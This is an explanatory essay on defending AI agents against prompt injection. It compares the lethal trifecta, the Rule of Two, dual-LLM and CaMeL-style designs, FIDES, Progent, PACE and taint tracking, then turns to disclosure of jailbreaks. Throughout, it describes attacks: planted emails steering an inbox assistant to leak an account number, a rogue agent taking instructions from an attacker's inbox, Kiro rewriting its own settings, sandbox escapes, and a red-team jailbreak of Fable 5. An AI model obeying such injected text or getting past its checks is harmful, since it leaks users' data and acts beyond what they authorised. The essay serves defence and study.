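Few developers will assign an integrity level to every file and tool, so several people have proposed rules that are easier to remember. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The inbox assistant has all three. If any one were missing, the attacker would have nothing worth taking, no way to give the agent an order, or no way to get the data out.

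Willison lists seventeen cases between April 2023 and June 2025 in which researchers found this kind of flaw in real products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that could send data out. This is good evidence for the security framing, because the vendors could have retrained the model or added a filter but mostly chose to close the channel instead.

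That remedy isn't available when users assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, lets a user install one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages. Each tool may be safe alone, but neither maker controls the combination. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination altogether, which means giving up one of the three properties.

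Willison's rule covers only data theft, so it misses an email that gets an assistant to delete the rest of the inbox, which requires no outside channel. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on his rule but also covers this case. It says that within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant.

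| What the agent lacks | How the email assistant would work | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| Sensitive data and systems | It runs in a test environment | Nearly everything an email assistant is for |
| Freedom to act or send | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Unattended replies to new contacts |

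Removing sensitive data makes more sense for a research assistant, which can browse the web in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) without the user's logged-in accounts. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it might start on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta says this switch must be one-way, presumably because whatever the agent read on the web remains in the text it is working from.

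All of this depends on somebody labelling the inputs correctly. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a similar scheme that marks each risk with a colour, and warns that attackers often find ways to manipulate input that people once trusted. For example, an attacker can take over a friend's email account. Meta also acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still give misinformation, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. Some popular uses, such as an agent that works in the background, don't fit the rule because nobody is there to approve anything. Meta is researching whether other models could give approval in those cases, which would again make the monitor something an attacker can fool.

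### Six ways to separate reading from acting

Developers can use a rule of thumb to decide which combinations to avoid, but they still need to know how to build the product. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs they can use. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

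The strictest pattern is the action selector. The developer writes a fixed list of actions, and the model picks one in response to the user's request but never sees the result. This suits a customer service bot that can send a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. The inbox assistant could open the inbox for the user but couldn't summarise it, because the model isn't allowed to read the mail.

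In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model must list its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, though it may see their results afterwards. If the user asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant plans to read the mail and show a summary. The stranger's email can't add a bank lookup to that list, but it can still affect what the plan produces. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, a planted calendar entry can change what the boss reads but not who receives the message. A broad plan also protects very little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a file assistant allowed only to find and move files could still move sensitive ones to a public drive. The user also gives up tasks in which the next step depends on what the assistant finds.

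The code-then-execute pattern replaces the list with a short program, which is more flexible because it can include conditions and repeated steps. But the model still has to plan for every case before it reads anything, and a planted calendar entry can still alter the message to the boss. CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich, uses this pattern. FIDES instead enforces limits through labels on data, and Progent through rules for each tool call.

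Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model talks to the user and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, carries material between them. For the mail summary, the steps would be:

1. The privileged model asks for the new mail. The orchestrator fetches it, stores it as $MAIL and tells the privileged model only that $MAIL exists.
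2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $MAIL. The orchestrator gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $SUMMARY.
3. The privileged model asks the orchestrator to show $SUMMARY to the user.

The stranger's email can fool the quarantined model completely, but that model can't look up an account number. The privileged model can, but it never reads the email. The email can still corrupt the summary, and the quarantined model also holds all the other new messages, so the orchestrator must make sure the summary contains no link or image that could leak them. The drawback is that if a user says "deal with anything urgent", the privileged model can't read the mail to decide what that involves.

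The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate quarantined model and restricts the answer, for example to yes or no. If a user wants to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, one model per file decides whether the file is an invoice, and another component collects and sends those that are. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can cause that file to be sent by mistake but can't affect the other files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend this pattern for screening CVs. It would stop one applicant from sabotaging a rival's assessment, though a hidden instruction could presumably still raise the applicant's own score. The developer has to give up free-form answers and any judgement that requires reading two documents together.

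The remaining pattern, context minimisation, deals with text from the user. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes a reply from the results. This stops the deleted words from influencing the reply, but it also loses any relevant information the query left out, which in a medical chatbot might be a detail about the patient's circumstances.

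Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since a single one is unlikely to cover every threat. The restrictions can make an agent much less useful. In their safest design for a coding agent, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. The agent loses the explanations and worked examples, which are often why programmers read documentation. Red Hat says of a similar design that developers must tailor it to each application, so a platform can't supply one version to everyone. An attacker can also still cause the unprivileged models to waste time and money.

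### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is one of the clearest examples of this approach. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the optional setting in February for company, education and healthcare accounts, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting limits or turns off live web access, images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services, and file downloads. ChatGPT can still browse, but only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

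If the inbox assistant worked this way, the stranger's email could still fool it into looking up the account number, but the assistant couldn't send the number out by fetching a page. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted in Willison (2026), the mode is meant to prevent the final stage of data theft, but an injection could still affect the accuracy of an answer.

Willison likes the design because the controls don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could subvert. He also concludes that ChatGPT's default settings must lack robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the lost functionality is worthwhile for people at higher risk. Administrators can allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, because some work depends on them. Each exception is a possible way for data to leak,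 so a company's protection depends on which exceptions it allows.

OpenAI leaves a similar choice to users of Codex, its coding agent. A developer can give Codex internet access and restrict that access to a list of sites and certain kinds of request. The setting carries an "Elevated Risk" label. OpenAI plans to remove such labels when its protections have improved enough for general use.

### What broke in July 2026

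Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in roughly ten days that July. In one case, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, start tasks that read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw was still present in mid-July, almost two months after Manifold told Anthropic about it.

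Two limits reduced the damage. After an earlier flaw, Anthropic had restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so the other extension couldn't give Claude instructions of its own. In the default mode, the user also had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Users who had chosen "Act without asking" skipped that approval, and Manifold raised its severity score for them from 7.7 to 9.6 out of 10. The result was the same whichever Claude model the user had selected.

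Manifold classes this as indirect prompt injection, but no untrusted text misled the model. The prompts were Anthropic's own, so a classifier that checked them would have found nothing wrong. Claude was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, using the owner's authority for somebody else. This supports the security framing's diagnosis but gives less support to its remedy, because the bug was in the ordinary software that was supposed to enforce the limits.

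Another case involved agents that companies run inside ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, Zenity Labs found that an attacker could create an agent under an employee's account. The agent had the employee's identity and app permissions, skipped the usual approvals, and checked the attacker's inbox for new instructions every five minutes. If least privilege had kept the new agent from inheriting those permissions, it would have been nearly useless to the attacker.

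Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security company's monthly digest, lists further cases from July. A web page could make Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, change its own settings and run an attacker's software with the developer's privileges. Anderson's condition about tampering is meant to prevent this, and a later version of Kiro fixed it. Researchers also documented seven escapes from the sandboxes of four coding tools. The agents rarely broke the sandbox itself, and the damage usually came through trusted software outside it. Adversa AI attributes the month's attacks to content the agent read rather than code the attacker ran, but this can't be right for Claude for Chrome, where the attacker needed an extension running in the user's browser.

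### Whether a limited agent is still useful

Someone who buys an AI assistant probably wants it to handle tasks that nobody planned for, and each of these limits makes it less able to do that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this tradeoff. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models, so they ask which narrower agents could do useful work safely.

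They argue that for many jobs the loss is small. They describe an email and calendar assistant much like the one in the running example. The user decides what the assistant should do, and it is "very unlikely" that strangers' messages ought to change which actions it takes or in what order. If a user asks it to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the plan must allow for recipients who aren't known yet, but it doesn't need instructions from anyone's email. Willison makes a related point about the trifecta, arguing that restricting how data can leave the system reduces its usefulness far less than removing private data or outside content.

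For actions that remain risky, the usual safeguard is to ask the user for approval. This works tolerably when the user is at a desk and can read a draft before it is sent, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it is much harder through a voice interface. They also warn that tired users approve things they shouldn't, and that even a careful user may miss data hidden in a draft. Asking for approval too often therefore makes the system less convenient and loses some of the safety that approval provides.

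One of their own sample requests, "Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting", is harder to accommodate because the sender's text has to influence what the assistant looks up. A fixed plan can make sure the reply goes only to the sender, but that doesn't help if the sender is the attacker. Under the rule that David C relays, the assistant couldn't search the user's mail after reading the request. The user would have to choose what to disclose, or check the reply closely enough to notice anything that shouldn't be there.

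Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't show how often real work looks like this, because their ten case studies are worked designs and not measurements of people using the products. Their judgement seems plausible for booking a table or sorting invoices, but less convincing for a coding agent that has to learn from whatever documentation it finds.

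## Taint tracking and capabilities, step by step

Under Biba's rules, reading one newsletter from an unknown sender lowers the integrity of the whole assistant. Taint tracking is less disruptive because it labels only the newsletter and anything the assistant computes from it. The labels matter only at sinks, the points where data leaves the system or takes effect, such as when the assistant sends an email or fetches a web address.

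### How labels combine

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning worked out in the 1970s how such labels should combine. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply her rules to AI agents. They give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label, trusted or untrusted, shows whether an outsider could have influenced the data. The confidentiality label, public or secret, shows who may see it.

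The labels form a lattice. This means that they have an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to", and that any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that covers both. Trusted ⊑ untrusted, because treating a trusted value as untrusted does no harm, while the reverse could. Public ⊑ secret for the same reason. If a program computes *y* from the values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

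label(*y*) = label(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ),

and a sink whose policy sets the limit *p* accepts *y* only if label(*y*) ⊑ *p*. One untrusted input therefore makes the whole result untrusted, and one secret input makes it secret.

A label can list the people allowed to read a piece of data instead of marking it public or secret. The join of two labels is then the list of people who appear on both. Suppose the user and the stranger may both read the stranger's email, but only the user may read the account number. Then only the user may read a text that draws on both, so the assistant can't send that text to the stranger.

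In the original attack on the inbox assistant, the email is untrusted and public, while the account number is trusted and secret. The web request that sends the number out depends on both, so it is untrusted and secret, the most restrictive of the four combinations. Its destination is a public sink. Untrusted input, secret data and a public sink are the three parts of Willison's trifecta, written as labels that software can check.

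### Explicit and implicit flows

If a program copies the account number into a web address, the information flows explicitly, because the number is there in the address. An implicit flow is harder to notice:

```
if balance > 10000:
    fetch_page("https://example.com/hello")
```

The address contains nothing from the bank, but whoever runs the site learns from the visit that the user has more than 10,000 in the account. A tracker can catch this by keeping an extra label for the program's current position. Whenever the program tests a condition, the tracker adds the condition's label to everything that happens inside the branch. The balance is secret, so the visit counts as secret too, and the tracker blocks it. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) build a small programming language for agents around this method, which they also trace to Denning's work.

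Implicit flows affect integrity as well, and a prompt injection usually involves one. The stranger's email causes the assistant to look up the account number, but the tool call need not contain any of the email's words. A tracker that looked only for copied text would not flag the lookup.

### Why a model's output inherits every label

In an ordinary program, the line `c = a + b` shows that `c` depends only on `a` and `b`. In a language model, any part of the input may affect any word of the output, and the surrounding software can't determine which parts did. Costa and colleagues therefore label each output with the join of the labels on everything the model was given, including tool descriptions.

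This is safe, but it causes over-tainting, where values get restrictive labels even though the restricted data had no real effect on them. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, its conversation is untrusted, and so is every tool call it writes afterwards. Garby and colleagues point out that if an agent reads something untrusted, makes a mistake and tries again, the second attempt builds on the first and inherits its label. Their own agent avoids this by writing and correcting its program against made-up tool responses, and it uses real data only when the program works.

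Costa and colleagues measured the damage on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. They ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in an ordinary agent loop with software that checked labels before each tool call. They compared this with FIDES, their own design, which tries to limit over-tainting. These runs included no attacks.

| Share of tasks completed (%) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
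|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, labels checked | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, labels checked | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With label checking, the ordinary agent failed nearly four-fifths of the Slack tasks it could otherwise do. Travel tasks did not have this problem because the policy lets many of their tools run in an untrusted conversation as long as no secret leaks. For the other tasks, the designer has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

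### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps all untrusted text away from the planning model. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it builds on his dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Because that model receives only the request, a stranger's email can't add a line that looks up the account number.

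But the dual-LLM pattern has a weakness, which Willison credits the CaMeL paper with finding. An attacker who can't change the plan may still be able to change the data that the plan uses. Suppose the assistant can also send email, and the user writes: "Send my account number to the letting agency. Their address is in their last message." The privileged model writes:

```
1  number  = get_account_number()
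2  mail    = find_latest_mail("letting agency")
3  address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the agency's address", mail)
4  send_email(to=address, body=number)
```

This is the right plan, but if the search on line 2 returns a message from the stranger, the quarantined model may return the stranger's address on line 3, and line 4 would then send the number to that address.

To prevent this, CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches capabilities to every value. In security, a capability is an unforgeable permission attached to a value or component. Hardy's repair for the compiler, in which each request carries the specific permission it relies on, used the same idea. CaMeL's version is closer to a label. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it records where a value came from and who may read it. Neither model can alter this record, because only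 the interpreter writes it. By the time the program reaches line 4, the interpreter holds the following:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `number` | The bank's system, which is trusted | The user |
| `mail` | An outside sender, who is untrusted | The user and the sender |
| `address` | `mail`, through the quarantined model, so untrusted | The user and the sender |

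Before it runs any tool, the interpreter calls that tool's policy, which is an ordinary function. A simple one for sending email would be:

```
def check_send_email(to, body):
    if is_trusted(to):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("The recipient does not come from the user.")
```

The interpreter blocks the call on line 4, after the program has fetched the number but before anything leaves the system. The policy doesn't depend on the email's content, so the stranger gains nothing by rewording the email. A stricter policy could also check whether the recipient is allowed to read `number`. The call would fail that check too, since only the user may read `number`.

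The policy would also refuse the letting agency's real address, because that address came from an email too. Willison suggests that the system could ask the user to approve an unknown recipient. The user then has to check whether the address is right, which is much less work than supervising the whole task, but a tired person can still get it wrong. If the user had typed the address into the request, the system would have trusted it from the start and would not have needed to ask.

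CaMeL's own results on AgentDojo are good. With OpenAI's o3 model, according to figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, or about three times as much input per completed task. A smaller, cheaper model can do the quarantined reading, which might recover some of the cost. Willison adds that this model could run on the user's computer, so the company providing the larger model would never see the user's mail.

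Writing and maintaining the policies is a burden that is harder to measure. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

Two later projects extend CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues check the program before it starts, so that an agent doesn't spend an hour on a task only to have its last step blocked. Of the 28 CaMeL policies they tried to reproduce for AgentDojo, 22 could be fully checked from the program alone. The others depended on facts not known in advance, such as who has access to a shared file. Their checker can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. In a test without attacks, using Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL and the new checker blocked the same 17 of the 97 tasks. Checking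 earlier therefore saves effort but doesn't fix over-tainting.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) deals with agents that delegate work to other agents. If the first agent puts a value from an email into the instructions it writes for the second, the second agent's privileged model reads that value and loses its protection. The paper's extended interpreter passes the value separately, as a variable whose contents that model can't see.

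### FIDES: labels inside the planner

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before any tool runs. FIDES works one step at a time, and its planner can receive any tool result that wouldn't add restrictions to its conversation.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation so far. A message's date might be trusted because the mail system generated it, so the planner sees it. The body is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents, as CaMeL's program can.

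Sometimes the next step depends on what is inside. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. In FIDES, this takes five steps:

1. The planner calls the mail tool, and FIDES hides the bodies in a variable.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the variable contains a meeting request, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
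3. The planner looks at the answer.
4. If it is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into a new variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The third step exposes the planner to just one bit of untrusted data. FIDES includes an answer's type in its label, so a policy can treat an untrusted yes or no more leniently than untrusted free text. An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so an attacker can't use it to write an instruction. Garby and colleagues do something similar with a command called endorse, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted and appears in the program where a reviewer can see it.

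A single bit can still do harm if it determines whether a payment goes out. This method is reasonable when the user could tolerate either answer, as when a wrong one only adds an unwanted calendar entry, but much less reasonable when a wrong answer would cause serious harm.

FIDES can apply different rules to different arguments of the same tool. For example, a policy might require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message body, so the assistant can send the user's manager a summary of web pages. In the letting agency example, this policy would stop the email at the same point as CaMeL's, because the address is untrusted. If the planner had read the stranger's email directly, its whole conversation would be untrusted, and FIDES would refuse any consequential call the planner wrote.

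Costa and colleagues chose not to track every implicit flow of secret information. An outsider who sees which tools the assistant calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the data behind those decisions. The researchers argue that preventing this would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the assistant has read anything secret. Their choice seems right for an assistant that has to read private mail and act on it, but it means the guarantee covers copied data and not everything an observer might infer.

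With no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that AgentDojo had misjudged or that did no harm the policies were meant to prevent. They had labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so every attack arrived in a field already labelled correctly. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so an injection in data that someone forgot to label would count as trusted.

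FIDES with checks completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent with checks but 34 points fewer than the ordinary agent without them. About 24 of those 34 points were lost before any policy was applied, largely because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, so a better model should recover much of the loss. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, and current models are far stronger than either. But a better model won't recover the banking tasks in which the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, because FIDES blocks many of them on purpose.

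Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as requiring the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads. The share ranges from 5% in office work to 44% in banking. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that real agents often have to follow a configuration file or react to what they find, so benchmarks where users specify nearly everything in advance overstate the performance of designs that keep outside text away from the planner. If so, CaMeL's 77% is probably higher than it would be for a coding agent, and how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the kind of work its users do.

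### Progent: rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the data unlabelled and controls only the tool calls. A policy is a list of rules, each allowing or forbidding calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. Ordinary software checks every call against the list and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Their example is a request that a fixed plan could not handle. The user asks the agent to do the tasks in Alice's to-do email. A language model reads the request and writes the first policy, which allows only a search for that email. The task in the email is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model then proposes a second policy that also allows the agent to read mail, look up Slack details and post a message. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", a third policy restricts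 messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

The difficulty is that the model updating the policy reads the same emails as the agent, so an injection could persuade it to add a rule for sending email. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. If

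*A*(*P*_new) ⊆ *A*(*P*_old),

the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison, so the result doesn't depend on what any model believes. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Users' tasks succeeded about as often as before. In these runs, the system approved every expansion of permissions automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user. It is a fair worst case, but it removes the guarantee that permissions can't grow without review, so the fall to 1.0% mostly shows that GPT-4o writes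 suitably narrow rules. Even the first policy, written from the user's request and never updated, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that the reviewer's job would be manageable. But a long task may involve many updates, so a user could be asked for approval in well over 6% of tasks.

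Progent is also easier to add to an existing product. It sits between the agent and its tools, while CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent. In one mode, users can install Progent as a proxy without changing the agent's code. But calls to tools built into the agent don't pass through the proxy, so this mode fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every action.

Progent handles the letting agency example less reliably than CaMeL because it doesn't label values. The model writes the first policy before it has the agency's address. If that policy leaves out the email tool, adding it later counts as an expansion, and the user can check the address. If the policy allows email to any address, a stranger's address already satisfies it. An update restricting email to only the stranger's address would then count as a narrowing and take effect without anyone seeing it. The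 result depends on how carefully the model wrote the first policy, whereas CaMeL treats the address as untrusted however the model writes the program.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to choose one permitted product over another. They also exclude attacks that only change what the agent writes. CaMeL's labels could record that the agent's text came from an untrusted page, but that wouldn't tell the user whether the text was wrong.

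### PACE: where a value came from, and what the user asked for

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, combine the two approaches. Just before each tool call runs, PACE makes two separate checks.

In one check, PACE works out what the call would actually do, such as which file it would change, and compares that with permissions that the software derives from the user's request. Each permission is limited to a purpose, a resource, certain arguments, a budget and an expiry time, and nothing a model writes can create or widen one. These permissions are closer to traditional capabilities than CaMeL's labels are.

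The other check uses a graph of how data has moved during the session. PACE looks for a path from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it looks for the lowest-weight set of links it could cut to break the path. It can cut only links that belong to the proposed call, because the earlier calls have already happened. Breaking the path therefore usually means blocking the call.

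PACE compares the arguments of each call with values it has seen before, rather than carrying labels through the model. It can recognise protected data in a fixed set of encodings, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses data the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. In those cases, PACE has to rely on the permission check. That check would stop the assistant from sending a reworded version of the user's bank details to a stranger, because the user never asked it to write to that person.

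PACE was tested on eight benchmarks with three families of models. In 79 comparisons with other defences, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced task completion by at most three percentage points, much less than FIDES did, though the models and tasks were different. In a small search, an adaptive attacker looked for ways to make the agent exceed its permissions and failed on all 30 targets. Even if the true success rate were nearly 10%, the attacker would fail on all 30 about one time in twenty.

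Li and colleagues prove PACE's guarantees for a strict version, in which a blocked path stays blocked and the software rechecks the final call, but their experiments used a more lenient version. That version can restore a call after one check has blocked it, or repair a call and run it without rechecking it. This leniency may partly explain the low loss of useful work, so a company that wanted the guarantees shouldn't assume it would get the same task completion.

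### Tracking influence through the model

Over-tainting would mostly disappear if software could identify which parts of the input a model had used. Costa and colleagues describe a method from Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the few messages that influenced an answer, then has the model answer again given only those messages. The second answer can have a less restrictive label because the model wrote it without reading the other messages. If the selection leaves out something important, the answer gets worse, but it still can't contain anything from the messages the model didn't see.

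Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to measure the influence directly. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log of a finished session and looks for three ways in which untrusted data might have reached a sink:

- **Rewording.** An agent may read a confidential patient note and put the facts into a memo in different words. NeuroTaint compares the meaning of the two texts, so it can connect them even if they share no phrases.
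- **Decisions.** A web page may cause an agent to call a different tool without any of the page's text appearing in the call. NeuroTaint replaces the page with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call.
- **Memory.** An agent may save a document on Monday and use it in a report on Thursday. NeuroTaint stores the document's origin with it, so the connection survives between sessions.

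Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios to test this. Of the flows that NeuroTaint reported, 92.1% were real, and it found 93.5% of all the real flows. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, was 0.928, while FIDES scored 0.522. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES because Cai and colleagues wrote the benchmark around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. They also count it as an error when a system flags a path from a web page to a report but nothing harmful travelled along it. FIDES treats such paths as risky by design, because it has to decide before the report goes out, without knowing what the model did with the page.

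NeuroTaint analyzes events only after they happen, so it would detect the theft of the account number after the stranger had it. A company could still use it to learn how data escaped or which of its agents' behaviors are dangerous. Using it to relax the labels on a live agent would be much riskier. It missed 6.5% of real flows on a fixed set of scenarios, and an attacker who knew that the agent relied on it could keep rewording a message until NeuroTaint failed to detect the message's influence.

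## The case for handling jailbreaks as reportable vulnerabilities

CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and PACE all treat the user's request as trusted, so none of them helps when the user is the attacker. Filters stop many jailbreaks but miss some, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. Software companies have faced a similar problem for decades. They know their products contain undiscovered flaws, so they invite outsiders to report them, rank the reports by severity and fix the worst first. Whoever finds a flaw usually waits for the fix before publishing the details.

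Some researchers want AI companies to treat jailbreaks as reportable vulnerabilities. This third view takes its procedures from computer security, although the resulting fix is usually a better filter.

### What companies count as a vulnerability

Most companies accept reports of injections and reject reports of jailbreaks. Google pays between $100 and $13,337 for reports of ways to abuse its products. An injection qualifies under the March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account. A jailbreak that produces forbidden content in the user's own session doesn't qualify, and Google sends people who find one to a separate channel for content complaints. Google also rejects reports of harmful things that people can already do with other tools, such as finding flaws in open-source software.

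OpenAI draws a similar line when deciding which flaws get a CVE number (OpenAI, 2025). CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own identifier. OpenAI issues numbers for flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. It excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them elsewhere.

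In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that don't meet the definition of a security flaw. The programme accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent and make it leak private data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological weapons.

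The 50% rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor guide to danger. An attacker probably doesn't care whose assistants are hijacked, and an injection that works 5% of the time will hijack about 50 if it is emailed to 1,000 people who use one.

Some injections get CVE numbers. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an indirect injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email could make Copilot leak the recipient's private data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and listed it as CVE-2025-32711. OpenAI generally doesn't issue CVE numbers for flaws on its servers, so an equally serious flaw in ChatGPT might not have received one.

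EchoLeak fits the catalogue because it let a stranger take a customer's data, which is a breach of confidentiality. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a weapon, no customer loses data and the service keeps running. The people in danger may never have used the product. A catalogue built around the product's security has no obvious place for that harm.

### Whether the flaw belongs to the model

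The chip maker NVIDIA, which also has a team that tests AI systems by attacking them, argues that models should almost never receive CVE numbers. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* mainly compares jailbreaks to a form of SQL injection in which the database answers the attacker's queries as designed, and the fault lies in the website that passed them on. A jailbroken model likewise turns input into output as it was trained to. On this view, the fault lies in the application that failed to detect or limit the hostile input.

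NVIDIA would ask two questions before giving a model a CVE number. The first is whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee. The second is whether the problem is specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no for a jailbreak. Every language model is open to this kind of attack, and an entry that only said so would give users nothing to act on. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because that fault is in one particular file that users can identify and stop using.

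This is a good argument about a bare model, but it is less convincing for a product like Fable 5, which has classifiers around the model. Someone who gets past a particular version of a classifier has found a specific flaw, and the developer can retrain that classifier. By NVIDIA's reasoning, the flaw would belong to the application. It might still not qualify for a CVE number, because the harm falls outside the product. But a company doesn't need a CVE number to accept a report, judge how serious the flaw is and try to fix it.

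### The shutdown of Fable 5

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen when nobody has agreed how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected.

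Testers had already found weaknesses in the safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a post from that day by Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Within a few hours of getting access, his team had built a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps with tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

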